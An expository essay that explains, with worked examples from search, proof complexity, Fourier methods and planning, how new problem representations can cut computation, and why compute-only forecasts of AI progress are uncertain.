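# How New Representations Change Problem Difficulty, and Why Compute-Based AI Forecasts Remain Uncertain

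## What compute-only forecasts assume about algorithms

A compute-based forecast predicts when some future achievement, usually an advance in artificial intelligence, will happen by estimating how much computation it takes and when somebody will have that much. Forecasters like the approach because computing power has grown steadily for decades and is easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The amount of computation an achievement takes is harder to estimate, because the estimate is normally based on a particular method of solving the problem, and people keep finding better methods. Most of these are slightly faster than earlier ones, but occasionally somebody represents the problem differently and can solve it with a few lines of arithmetic instead of a search that no computer could finish. A forecaster who counts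 only operations is assuming something about how often that happens, even if the forecast doesn't mention it.

### One puzzle in several representations

In the eight queens puzzle, the player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Before a computer can search for a solution, someone has to decide what counts as a state and what counts as a step. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call this choice "problem formulation" in *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Representation is the broader term for how a problem is encoded, including its states, variables, operations and notation.

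The simplest formulation in the chapter lets the computer put the next queen on any empty square. It has 64 choices for the first queen, 63 for the next and so on down to 57, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ sequences. A more restrictive formulation puts each new queen in the leftmost empty column, on a square that no earlier queen attacks. Pollett (2017), in notes for a course at San José State University, gives the size of this search as 2,057. The board and the solutions are the same, but the search is smaller by a factor of roughly 87 billion.

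A blind search tries possibilities without any hint about where the answer lies. If each step offers b choices (the branching factor) and a solution takes d steps (the depth), the search examines about b to the power d possibilities. Reducing either number can therefore save a lot of computation, according to *Direction of Search*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. In the queens puzzle, d is 8 under both representations, but b drops from about 60 to the equivalent of about 2.6.

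Much smaller cuts compound too. A player can twist a Rubik's Cube in 18 ways at each move. In *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces*, Edelkamp and Korf (1998) exclude twists that only repeat or reorder earlier ones, which leaves an average of about 13.35 choices per move (the branching factor). Over 20 moves, that makes the search about 400 times smaller. They suggest comparing branching factors to choose between formulations of the same problem.

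A solver can place the eight queens without searching. If the rows are numbered 1 to 8, one solution puts the queens, column by column, in rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7, 5. A similar rule (the even numbers, then the odd ones, with a small shuffle for some board sizes) gives a solution for every board from 4 × 4 up. These boards form a problem class, a set of problems with enough shared structure that one method can solve them all. The rule does not solve some closely related problems. Nobody knows a formula for how many solutions a board has, and complete counts go only as far as the 27 × 27 board. If some queens are already on the board and the question is whether the rest will fit, the problem becomes NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has established a method that stays fast on every large case.

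The computation needed to solve the puzzle therefore depends on what the solver knows. Effective complexity is the computation needed to solve a problem class with the best representation and algorithm the solver has, and it can be far greater than the best possible method would require. A solver with only the plain formulation faces 10¹⁴ sequences, while one who knows the rule can write down eight numbers without a computer. Finding a new representation, such as this rule, also takes computation or research effort, called the discovery cost, but that effort is needed only once for the whole class.

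A representation that shrinks the search normally relies on some fact about the problem, and the solver can be wrong about that fact. A handout from Penn State describes a puzzle with 6,188 possibilities if the solver picks 5 items out of 17, but only 20 if the solver picks which 3 of 6 squares to remove. The handout then notes that this reasoning rests on an unstated assumption that all the squares are the same size. Without that assumption, the smaller search might miss answers.

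### The forecast as an inequality

Let C(t) be the physical compute available in year t, the number of operations somebody can actually run. Let R be the number of operations the task requires with the algorithms of some reference year, and let A(t) be the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since then. The forecast is the first year in which

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

The product on the left is effective compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient, one data centre does the work that three would have done in the reference year. In 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, built a forecasting model on an inequality of this form. The model splits C into the dollars spent on a training run and the FLOP each dollar buys.

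Current growth rates make the left side rise quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and investment about 2.5 times. Together these roughly match the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade. The report assumes algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but notes a newer estimate of about sixfold. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. It warns that the uncertainty in each factor compounds in the product.

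A strictly compute-only forecast holds A at 1. Epoch AI and Genewein and colleagues instead extend the recent trend in A, which is a more reasonable default but still an assumption about algorithms nobody has found yet. Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains largely to an accumulation of many incremental changes, which could plausibly continue. But they also call true paradigm shifts in AI nearly impossible to predict, and a record of mostly small improvements is poor evidence about whether large ones will occur.

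The inequality also applies the same factor A to every task. A new representation often lowers b or d, and the saving then depends on the size of the problem. Halving d, for example, reduces a cost of N operations to the square root of N. This is a gain of a factor of 10⁶ on a task of 10¹² operations and 10¹⁵ on a task of 10³⁰, so no single value of A describes both.

### Three meanings of "compute bound"

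Forecasters may mean any of three quantities by "compute bound", and they can easily switch between them without noticing.

The most literal of them is the supply of operations, meaning how many FLOP a company, or the whole world, can carry out by some date. Physics ultimately limits this supply. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation. Genewein and colleagues list both among the constraints on any future AI, however capable. These limits restrict how many operations anyone can run, but they don't determine how many a given task requires, so a solver with a better method can get more done under the same cap.

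A known algorithm sets an upper bound on the computation a problem requires. If an algorithm solves a problem in 10³⁰ operations, nobody needs more than that, though readers can easily mistake the figure for a lower bound. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of R a "soft-upper bound" because somebody may develop a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training large models to emulate it.

An upper bound can even come from a method nobody can use. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) starts from a common estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person lives for around a billion seconds by the age of 30, so about 10²⁴ FLOP of training should be enough for any cognitive task a person can do, given comparable data and the right learning algorithm. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years before Erdil wrote, but no superhuman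 systems had followed. Erdil takes this as evidence that existing algorithms were still worse than the brain's in many domains. If the brain estimate is right, the same capability has a high compute requirement with known algorithms and a lower one with an algorithm that must exist but that nobody had found. The forecast date depends heavily on which requirement the forecaster uses as R in the inequality.

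The number of operations a known method needs can support a claim about the latest date a problem will be solved, but not the earliest. Once that many operations are available, compute is no longer the obstacle, though a shortage of data or engineering still might be. A compute-only bound, however, is a claim about the earliest date. It states that nobody will solve the problem before a certain year, because until then too few operations will be available to run the known method. This conclusion follows only if something rules out every method that needs fewer operations.

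A proved lower bound rules out more efficient algorithms by showing that every algorithm of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, needs at least a certain amount of computation. Strong lower bounds for the tasks forecasters care about would give compute-only forecasts a sound basis, but nobody has them for those tasks or for most other problems of practical interest.

Researchers have proved only weak lower bounds on how much computation specific problems require. They often work with Boolean circuits, which are networks of two-input logic gates, and count the gates. A fast algorithm yields a small circuit, so a proof that a problem needs enormous circuits would rule out fast algorithms for it. Most functions do need enormous circuits, because there are far more possible functions of n bits than there are small circuits to compute them. But this counting argument doesn't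 show that any particular function needs one. For explicitly described functions, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the best proved lower bound on general circuits as about 3.1n gates, with a recent preprint reporting 3.5n. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) also contrasts the exponential bounds for most functions with the only linear bounds for explicit ones.

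3-SAT is a good test case because many practical problems translate into it. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a circuit for the problem needs at least about 2.43n gates. When n is a million, that is about 2.4 million gates, a trivial amount of work for a laptop. Practical solvers can take exponential time on the hardest formulas. The problem's true difficulty could lie almost anywhere between that lower bound and exponential time.

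Much stronger proofs exist for restricted kinds of computation. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* deals with circuits with a fixed number of layers, for which exponential lower bounds are established. These bounds do not apply to a solver who can add layers. Lower bounds also usually concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation than worst-case bounds suggest.

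Because unconditional proofs are so scarce, computer scientists rely on conditional lower bounds, which hold only if an unproved hypothesis is true. The typical argument shows how to turn a fast algorithm for some problem X into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so if 3-SAT has no fast algorithm, neither does X. Many such arguments assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, said in a 2012 lecture that it was about equally likely to be true or false, and Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. If the hypothesis is false, all the arguments that rely on it fail, though some of the problems may still be hard.

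### From 10³⁰ operations to 10¹⁵

Suppose the best known method for a problem takes 10³⁰ operations, and the most anyone can run today is 10²⁶. Both figures are invented, but the second is plausible, since Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, closing the gap of 10⁴ takes about 6.6 years (4ᵗ = 10⁴).

That answer looks robust, because various plausible inputs still give a date within the decade. If R is ten times the estimate, the date is only 1.7 years later. If algorithms improve threefold a year on top of the growth in compute, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the wait falls to 3.7 years.

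Suppose a reformulation halves the exponent. The old search might have had 10 choices at each of 30 steps, while a solution in the new representation takes 15 steps. The new search requires 10¹⁵ operations, which is 10¹¹ times fewer than today's hardware can perform. Even if each of those operations required a billion extra ones, the search would still be feasible today. Achieving the same gain through hardware alone would take about 25 years of fourfold annual growth.

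Compute figures don't show whether such a reformulation exists or when anyone will find it. Any forecast has to assume some yearly chance of finding it, and a compute-only forecast assumes a chance of zero. If the chance is actually 1 percent a year, the reformulation has about a 6 percent chance of arriving within the 6.6 years, and the original forecast is a decent one. At 5 percent a year, the chance over the whole period rises to 29 percent. At 20 percent a year, it is 77 percent, and the extrapolation of chip prices hardly matters.

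Genewein and colleagues give some reason to think zero is the wrong choice in general. They argue that brute-force search with more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. This is a broad judgement rather than a measured rate, and it doesn't establish whether any particular problem allows a large saving. Placing queens on an empty board turned out to allow one, but so far nobody has found one for counting the solutions on the same board under the same rules. It remains open how likely such reformulations are, how much they save, and for which problems.

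## How a new representation shrinks a search

A reformulation may reduce the computation a problem takes by a constant factor, which saves the same proportion on small and large cases. It may also lower an exponent, as when the hypothetical search fell from 10³⁰ operations to 10¹⁵, so that the saving grows with the problem. The largest savings come from replacing exponential growth with polynomial growth. For example, the computation needed to solve a puzzle might double with each added piece under the old representation, but rise only with the square or cube of the number of pieces under the new one. Computers can then routinely solve cases that none could finish before. The kind of saving and the range of other problems the new representation helps with both depend on which fact about the problem it exploits.

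### Subgoals and macro-operators

A subgoal is an intermediate state that a solver aims for on the way to the final one. With k evenly spaced subgoals, counting the final goal as the last, a blind search with branching factor b and depth d becomes k short searches of d/k steps each. Their costs add instead of multiplying:

bᵈ becomes k × b^(d/k).

With three choices at each of 20 steps, the full search covers 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Four subgoals five steps apart reduce this to 4 × 3⁵, or 972. Uneven spacing leaves more sequences to search, because the longest gap accounts for most of the total. Gaps of 10, 5, 3 and 2 steps give 59,328 sequences.

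Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* describes a safe with 10 dials of 100 settings each. Finding the combination by blind trial would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because each dial can be set in about 50 attempts and then left alone.

The formula holds only if the subgoals are independent in the way these dials are. The solver must know the subgoals, recognise when it has reached one, and be able to reach each without undoing the earlier ones. The next subgoal must also be a short search away, however the solver reached the previous one. Suppose this last condition fails, and the solver can reach each of the first three subgoals in three ways, only one of which leads to a solution. In the worst case it runs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 short searches instead of 4, for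 a total of 9,720. If all 243 five-step sequences reach the subgoal and only one leads to a solution, the total returns to about 3.5 billion.

Planning researchers call subgoals serializable if a solver can achieve them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) describes problems with n serializable subgoals that still take exponential time to solve, because their solutions are exponentially long.

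How fast the search grows depends on whether longer problems have more subgoals. If there are always four, a 40-step problem requires checking 4 × 3¹⁰, or about 236,000, possibilities. That is far fewer than 3⁴⁰, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the solution. If there is a subgoal every five steps, a 40-step problem requires checking 8 × 3⁵, or 1,944, possibilities, and doubling the length only doubles that number. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* derives this drop from exponential to linear growth, under stated assumptions, for planners that solve a simplified problem first and fill in the details afterwards.

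Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, presented ALPINE, a program that simplifies planning problems by leaving out details at first. If a robot has to move boxes between rooms, its first plan can ignore the doors, because the robot can open them on the way. The plan can't ignore a door that the robot has been asked to close, so ALPINE makes a separate simplification for each problem. Its method guarantees that filling in the details won't disturb what the simplified plan achieved, but there may be no way to fill them in.

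A Rubik's Cube has obvious subgoals, such as putting each small piece in its place, but they aren't serializable, because placing later pieces generally means moving earlier ones. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, estimated that a blind search at a million twists per second would take 700,000 years on average. He instead stored macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that a solver treats as a single move. Each macro may disturb finished pieces temporarily, but it ends with them restored and one more piece in place.

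The arithmetic is easier to follow in the Eight Puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 frame with one empty square. The empty square can be in 9 places. Once it is in its correct place, the first tile can be in 8 places, the second in 7, and so on down to 3 for the sixth, after which the last two tiles must already be right. The product of these seven numbers is 181,440, the number of solvable positions, while their sum is only 42. Korf's table has 42 entries, one for each possible place at each step. Seven need no moves because the piece is already in place, so 35 macros are enough to solve the puzzle from any solvable position without searching. For the full Rubik's Cube, 238 macros cover about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions.

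One table therefore serves every starting position. According to *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, if n variables describe a position, a full table solves any solvable case by applying n macros. But the method depends on the choice of variables. Korf's table for the Eight Puzzle lists where each tile is. Listing which tile is at each location would give the same information, but Korf points out that the method generally fails in that form. A move's effect on a tile depends only on where that tile and the empty square are, but its effect on a location depends on which tile is next to it.

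Planners often lack a complete table and instead add some macros to their basic moves. This lowers d but raises b. In the 20-step example, suppose a solution consists of five macros of four moves each. If the planner can choose from 10 macros and the 3 basic moves, the search covers 13⁵ sequences, or about 371,000. If it has macros for all 81 possible four-move sequences, the search covers 84⁵, or about 4.2 billion, which is more than it would cover without macros.

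Macros also help less when a solver already has good guidance. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) notes that even a perfectly guided search generates the alternatives at every step, or about b × d possibilities in total. In the example, that is 60 without macros and 65 with ten. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* reports a similar pattern for simplified versions of a puzzle with disks and pegs. Simplification exponentially reduces the work of a breadth-first search, which explores the whole space, but the benefit depends largely on how much of that space the solver would otherwise have explored.

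### Symmetry

Two states are equivalent if a solution from one immediately gives a solution from the other, so a solver needs to explore only one of them. If states come in groups of g equivalent states, a search through N states shrinks to about N/g states.

A chessboard, for example, has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection). A solver that treats rotated and reflected queen placements as the same has up to eight times fewer placements to consider. The saving is limited to this constant factor, however large the board is.

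Interchangeable objects allow much larger savings, because the number of equivalent states grows with the number of objects. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati, 2023) illustrates this with Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot carries balls from one room to another. If the planner gives each of 20 balls a name, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to distribute them between the two rooms. If it records only how many balls are in each room, there are 21. With a third room, the number falls from 3²⁰ to 231. For n balls in two rooms, it falls from 2ⁿ to n + 1, so it grows linearly instead of exponentially. The branching factor also falls, because the planner no longer has to choose which of several identical balls the robot picks up.

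This "bagged representation" works for every Gripper problem in which the balls are interchangeable. If one ball has to end up in a particular room, the planner must track it separately, and if each ball has its own destination, the planner can't merge any of them. Alarnaouti and colleagues therefore describe the technique as elegant but rarely applicable on its own.

### Invariants

An invariant is a quantity that no step can change. If its value at the start differs from its value at the goal, no sequence of steps can reach the goal, so a solver can rule out a solution without trying any sequences.

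In the mutilated chessboard problem, two opposite corners are missing from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A program that places dominoes one at a time will find vast numbers of arrangements that fail only at the last few pieces (a complete chessboard can be tiled in 12,988,816 ways). Colouring the squares makes the problem much easier. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing squares are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so there are always two more uncovered black squares than white ones, and the board can never be fully covered. This proves the task impossible without any search, and the same argument works for a square board of any size.

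The usual computer encoding of the problem leaves out the colours. It has a true-or-false variable for each possible domino position, and clauses requiring that exactly one domino cover each square. Many programs analyse such formulas with resolution, a rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a variable. From "A or B" and "not B or C", it derives "A or C". If repeated steps lead to a contradiction, the formula has no solution. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) notes that any resolution proof for the mutilated chessboard must be exponentially long. Resolution cannot concisely express the number of black squares.

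*Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) avoids the exponential growth by defining extra variables that record a count modulo 3. This is enough to detect a surplus of 2, because 2 isn't a multiple of 3. The proofs stay compact on boards as large as 1000 × 1000, where reusable lemmas shrink them by another factor of nine.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares solvers that were built for this class of puzzle and record their proofs in different formats. The solver using VeriPB, a format that allows reasoning about sums and inequalities, solved all five test cases and was about 356,000 times faster than the baseline, or about 13,000 times faster including the time to verify the proofs. The solver using the GRAT format solved three cases and was only 1.5 times faster, and the one using DPR solved one and was slower than the baseline. The solvers also used different search methods,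 and there were only five test cases, so the proof format may not explain the whole difference. But VeriPB's ability to express counting is a plausible reason for much of it.

The colour count proves that a tiling is impossible when the numbers of black and white squares differ, but it can't settle whether one exists when they are equal. Suppose somebody removes the two white neighbours of a black corner square and two black squares elsewhere. The colours now balance, but no domino can cover the corner. A further reformulation treats tiling as a matching problem, in which each black square must be paired with a neighbouring white one. Known algorithms solve matching problems in polynomial time, and they give the right answer for every region.

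### New variables

The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. To give this to a solver, let x(p, h) be true if pigeon p is in hole h. One clause per pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. A person can compare 11 with 10 and see that the formula has no solution, but a resolution proof has to derive a contradiction from the clauses.

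A straightforward resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has length about 2ⁿ times a polynomial. In 1985, Haken proved that every resolution proof of the principle is exponentially long. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* explains that the straightforward proof is therefore almost the best possible. Unlike the conditional bounds on 3-SAT, Haken's result depends on no unproved hypothesis. A forecaster could use it to argue that large pigeonhole formulas will remain out of reach for centuries, and would be right about any solver that used only resolution.

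The bound no longer applies if the solver can add definitions. Extended resolution lets it introduce a new variable at any point and define it in terms of existing ones. In 1976, Cook used this to turn the problem with n holes into the same problem with n − 1. Number the pigeons from 0 to n and the holes from 1 to n, and remove the last of each. For the remaining pigeons and holes, define

x′(p, h) = x(p, h) or (x(p, n) and x(n, h)).

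The rule keeps each remaining pigeon in its hole unless that hole was removed, in which case the pigeon moves to the removed pigeon's hole. If four pigeons could fit into three holes, applying this rule repeatedly would fit three into two, and then two into one, which is impossible.

Resolution can derive the clauses of the smaller problem from these definitions. According to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022), each reduction takes on the order of n³ clauses, so the whole proof takes on the order of n⁴. For 100 holes, ignoring constant factors, that is 10⁸ clauses, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Cook's definitions change the growth from exponential to polynomial, and the 2022 paper constructs shorter proofs that lower the exponent from 4 to 3.

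The same definitions work for every n, but they are specific to the pigeonhole principle. A solver that uses extended resolution still has to find suitable definitions for each new class of problem, and the rule doesn't specify which ones to use.

New variables can make up for a limited notation, but a richer notation can make them unnecessary. Frege systems, which are closer to textbook logic, allow any logical formula as a line of the proof, not only clauses. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) describes how Buss found polynomial-length pigeonhole proofs in these systems by expressing counting inside the logic.

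However, some additions don't help. One extension of resolution allows statements about parity (whether the number of true variables in a set is odd or even). *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) presents a proof that this system still needs exponentially many lines for a version of the pigeonhole problem that writes hole numbers in binary. For 2³² holes, the bound is e¹²⁸ lines, or about 10⁵⁵. Braun wrote the preprint with substantial assistance from AI models. If the proof holds, adding parity doesn't allow short proofs for this problem, though it can be extremely effective on others.

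### Change of basis

A list of numbers can describe the same object in different coordinate systems, and some calculations are far easier in one than in another. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, gives eigenvectors as an example. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a direction that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses, without mixing it with any other. If A has enough eigenvectors to serve as coordinates, it can be written as PDP⁻¹, where P converts from the new coordinates to the old ones and D is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors. When A multiplies itself k times, each P⁻¹ cancels the P next to it, which leaves

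Aᵏ = PDᵏP⁻¹.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The vector (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so applying the matrix to it ten times multiplies the (1, 1) part by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and leaves the other part unchanged. This gives (29,525, 29,524) without any matrix multiplication.

The size of this saving depends on the method it replaces. Computing the thousandth power of a matrix A by repeated multiplication takes 999 matrix multiplications. With eigenvectors it takes two, plus the work of finding the eigenvectors, and the number of matrix multiplications doesn't grow with the power. But repeatedly squaring A (A², A⁴, A⁸ and so on) and combining the results takes only 14 multiplications without changing coordinates, so the gain over that method is modest. The new coordinates also work for only one matrix, since a different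 matrix usually has different eigenvectors, and some matrices don't have enough eigenvectors to use this method.

A single change of coordinates can help with a whole class of problems that use convolution. Convolution combines two lists, a and b, into a third, c, whose entry at position m is the sum of all products aⱼ × bₘ₋ⱼ. Multiplying polynomials, filtering sound and blurring images all use this operation. For two lists of n numbers, the direct method takes about n² multiplications.

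A polynomial can be represented by its values at enough points instead of its coefficients. Consider (1 + 2x)(3 + 4x). At x = 1 the factors are 3 and 7, so the product is 21. At x = −1 both factors are −1, so the product is 1. Multiplying two polynomials in this form takes one multiplication per point. The Fourier transform F converts coefficients to values at a special set of complex numbers, and its inverse converts them back. It turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry product:

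F(a ∗ b) = F(a) × F(b).

Here both lists have enough zeros added at the end to make room for the longer result.

The change of representation saves time only if the conversion is fast, and calculating F directly also takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform avoids this by splitting a polynomial into its even and odd powers. The points where it evaluates the polynomial come in pairs, x and −x, which have the same square, so the solver can evaluate each half once per pair and use the results for both points. It keeps splitting the halves in the same way, which takes about n log n operations in total.

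For lists of 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), the direct method takes 1.1 × 10¹² multiplications. The Fourier method takes roughly 130 million steps for three transforms of twice that length, plus about two million multiplications between the transforms. The direct method therefore does about 8,000 times as much work. Both running times are polynomial, but the Fourier method lowers the exponent from 2 to just over 1, so its advantage grows with the length of the lists.

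Fourier introduced his representation to solve the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads through a material. A sine wave of temperature keeps its shape as it fades, so he wrote more complicated patterns as sums of sine waves and calculated how each one fades. Aenugu uses this as an example of an abstraction that was developed for one problem and later simplified many others involving differential equations.

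### Learning parity functions

A parity function takes n bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random inputs with their outputs and has to identify the subset from 2ⁿ candidates. A guess that is wrong by a single bit matches about half of the outputs, the same as any other wrong guess, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs.

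This defeats a broad class of learning methods. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. It can only query the average of some quantity over all examples, and each answer may be off by up to a small tolerance, τ. Many practical methods rely on such averages, including gradient descent with large batches of data.

Because parity functions are uncorrelated, the correct answer to any query is almost the same for nearly all of them. If the queried quantity lies between −1 and 1, at most 1/τ² functions can shift its average by more than the tolerance τ. The learner can receive the same answer for all the others. Each query then eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, so in the worst case the learner needs about 2ⁿ × τ² queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is more than 10²⁴. This bound applies even to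 a learner with unlimited computing power between queries, because it counts only the queries.

A learner that can see individual examples can treat them as equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 give the outputs 1, 1 and 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these examples mean

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

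Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset contains the first and third bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving simultaneous equations. With 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are normally enough, and solving the equations takes about a million (100³) simple operations.

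The growth changes from exponential to polynomial, and the method works for every parity function. But it needs every output to be correct. If one output in ten is wrong, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 38,000, and a single error can make the whole solution wrong. A learner could still succeed with 100 bits by trying many different sets of examples, but with 1,000 bits the chance of an error-free set falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this noisy version, and some cryptographic systems depend on the assumption that none exists.

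## Limits on what a new representation can save

Nobody knows whether some future representation will make noisy parity easy. For other problems, theory rules out certain savings no matter what anyone discovers later. Even where a large saving exists, finding it may take more computation than it saves.

### Averages over all problems

No notation can shorten everything. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ descriptions at least 20 bits shorter, so a notation can shorten fewer than one in 500,000 of those strings by 20 bits or more.

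Search has a similar limit. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of a million boxes. Someone who never opens the same box twice will open about 500,000 on average, whatever order they choose, so renumbering the boxes doesn't help. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems extend this to problems in which every candidate solution has a score. All algorithms that never retry a candidate perform equally well on average over every possible assignment of scores.

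Real solvers face a narrower range of problems. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), the no-free-lunch result holds for a smaller class only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among its candidates always gives another problem in the class. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, add that every problem must be equally likely, and work out the corresponding conditions for unequal probabilities.

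Few classes of problems are closed under permutation. With eight candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are 256 possible problems and about 10⁷⁷ classes of them. Only 511 of those classes are closed, because for each number of 1s, a closed class must contain either all the problems with that many 1s or none of them.

Practical problems are unlikely to form a closed class, as Igel and Toussaint argue in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. Moving one stop on a delivery route, for example, usually changes its length only slightly, so similar routes have similar scores. Shuffling the scores would destroy that pattern. A related theorem about machine learning shows that every learner classifies exactly half of unseen cases correctly, on average over all ways of dividing cases into two categories. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that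 this average is a poor guide to the learning problems people care about, because those problems share a lot of structure.

A forecaster therefore can't use these theorems to set an upper limit on the saving for any particular class of problems. They imply only that a saving must rely on some fact about the class, such as the interchangeable balls in Gripper. Such a fact may still save very little, since a class can be almost closed under permutation.

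### Problems with no fast algorithm

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. For example, some individual problems that can be solved in about 2ⁿ steps have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

The proof constructs such a problem, which is to decide whether a program n characters long answers "no" within 2ⁿ steps when given its own text as input. A computer can solve this by running the program for that many steps. Suppose some program D always solved it in polynomial time. Unused code can be added to D, if necessary, so that D finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. If D then answers "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if D answers "yes", the correct answer is "no". D is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

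A new representation can't avoid this result, because translating the problem counts as part of the algorithm. If translating the problem and solving the translated version were both fast, together they would be the fast algorithm that the theorem rules out. The result also applies to some familiar problems, such as a version of chess on an n × n board, where Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play takes exponential time. But their proof is about how the time grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't limit how quickly the ordinary 8 × 8 game could be solved.

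### Translating planning into something easier

For most problems, researchers have only conditional results. Planning is a useful example because people routinely translate planning problems into other forms. In STRIPS, a standard planning language, a problem consists of true-or-false variables, actions that change them, a starting state and a goal. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and every problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into any PSPACE-complete problem.

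In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2012) analyse what reformulation can do for planning. Suppose a polynomial-time translation turned every planning problem into one in an easier class, such as NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. All of PSPACE would then translate into NP too, making the two classes the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different, though nobody has proved it.

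People can translate planning into SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, which is in NP, because they limit the length of the plan. The translation typically needs separate variables for each step, and some plans are exponentially long. For instance, a planning problem can encode a binary counter with n digits and n actions. Counting from zero to the highest number then takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 50 digits, that is about 10¹⁵ steps, and the formula would be at least that large.

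No representation can make it quick to write out 10¹⁵ actions. A solver may still describe the plan briefly with nested macros, or show that a plan exists without producing it. In 3S, a restricted class of planning problems, it can do both in polynomial time even when the plans are exponentially long.

Bäckström and Jonsson also separate each planning problem into a domain (its variables and actions) and a task (its start and goal), and let the solver spend unlimited effort reformulating the domain in advance. The reformulated domain must have polynomial size, and a fast procedure must combine it with each new task. Even with unlimited preparation, planning as a whole can't move into NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which would merge an infinite series of complexity classes that most researchers think are distinct.

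If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, some domains have no compact representation that makes every task easy, however much effort goes into finding one. Bäckström and Jonsson apply this to macros, libraries of stored plans and abstractions such as those Knoblock's ALPINE generates. They note that Knoblock's method sometimes produces exponentially long plans for problems that have short ones. Their theorem doesn't immediately cover hints for a single task, such as extra subgoals, and they leave how to analyze those as an open question.

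### Easy cases of hard problems

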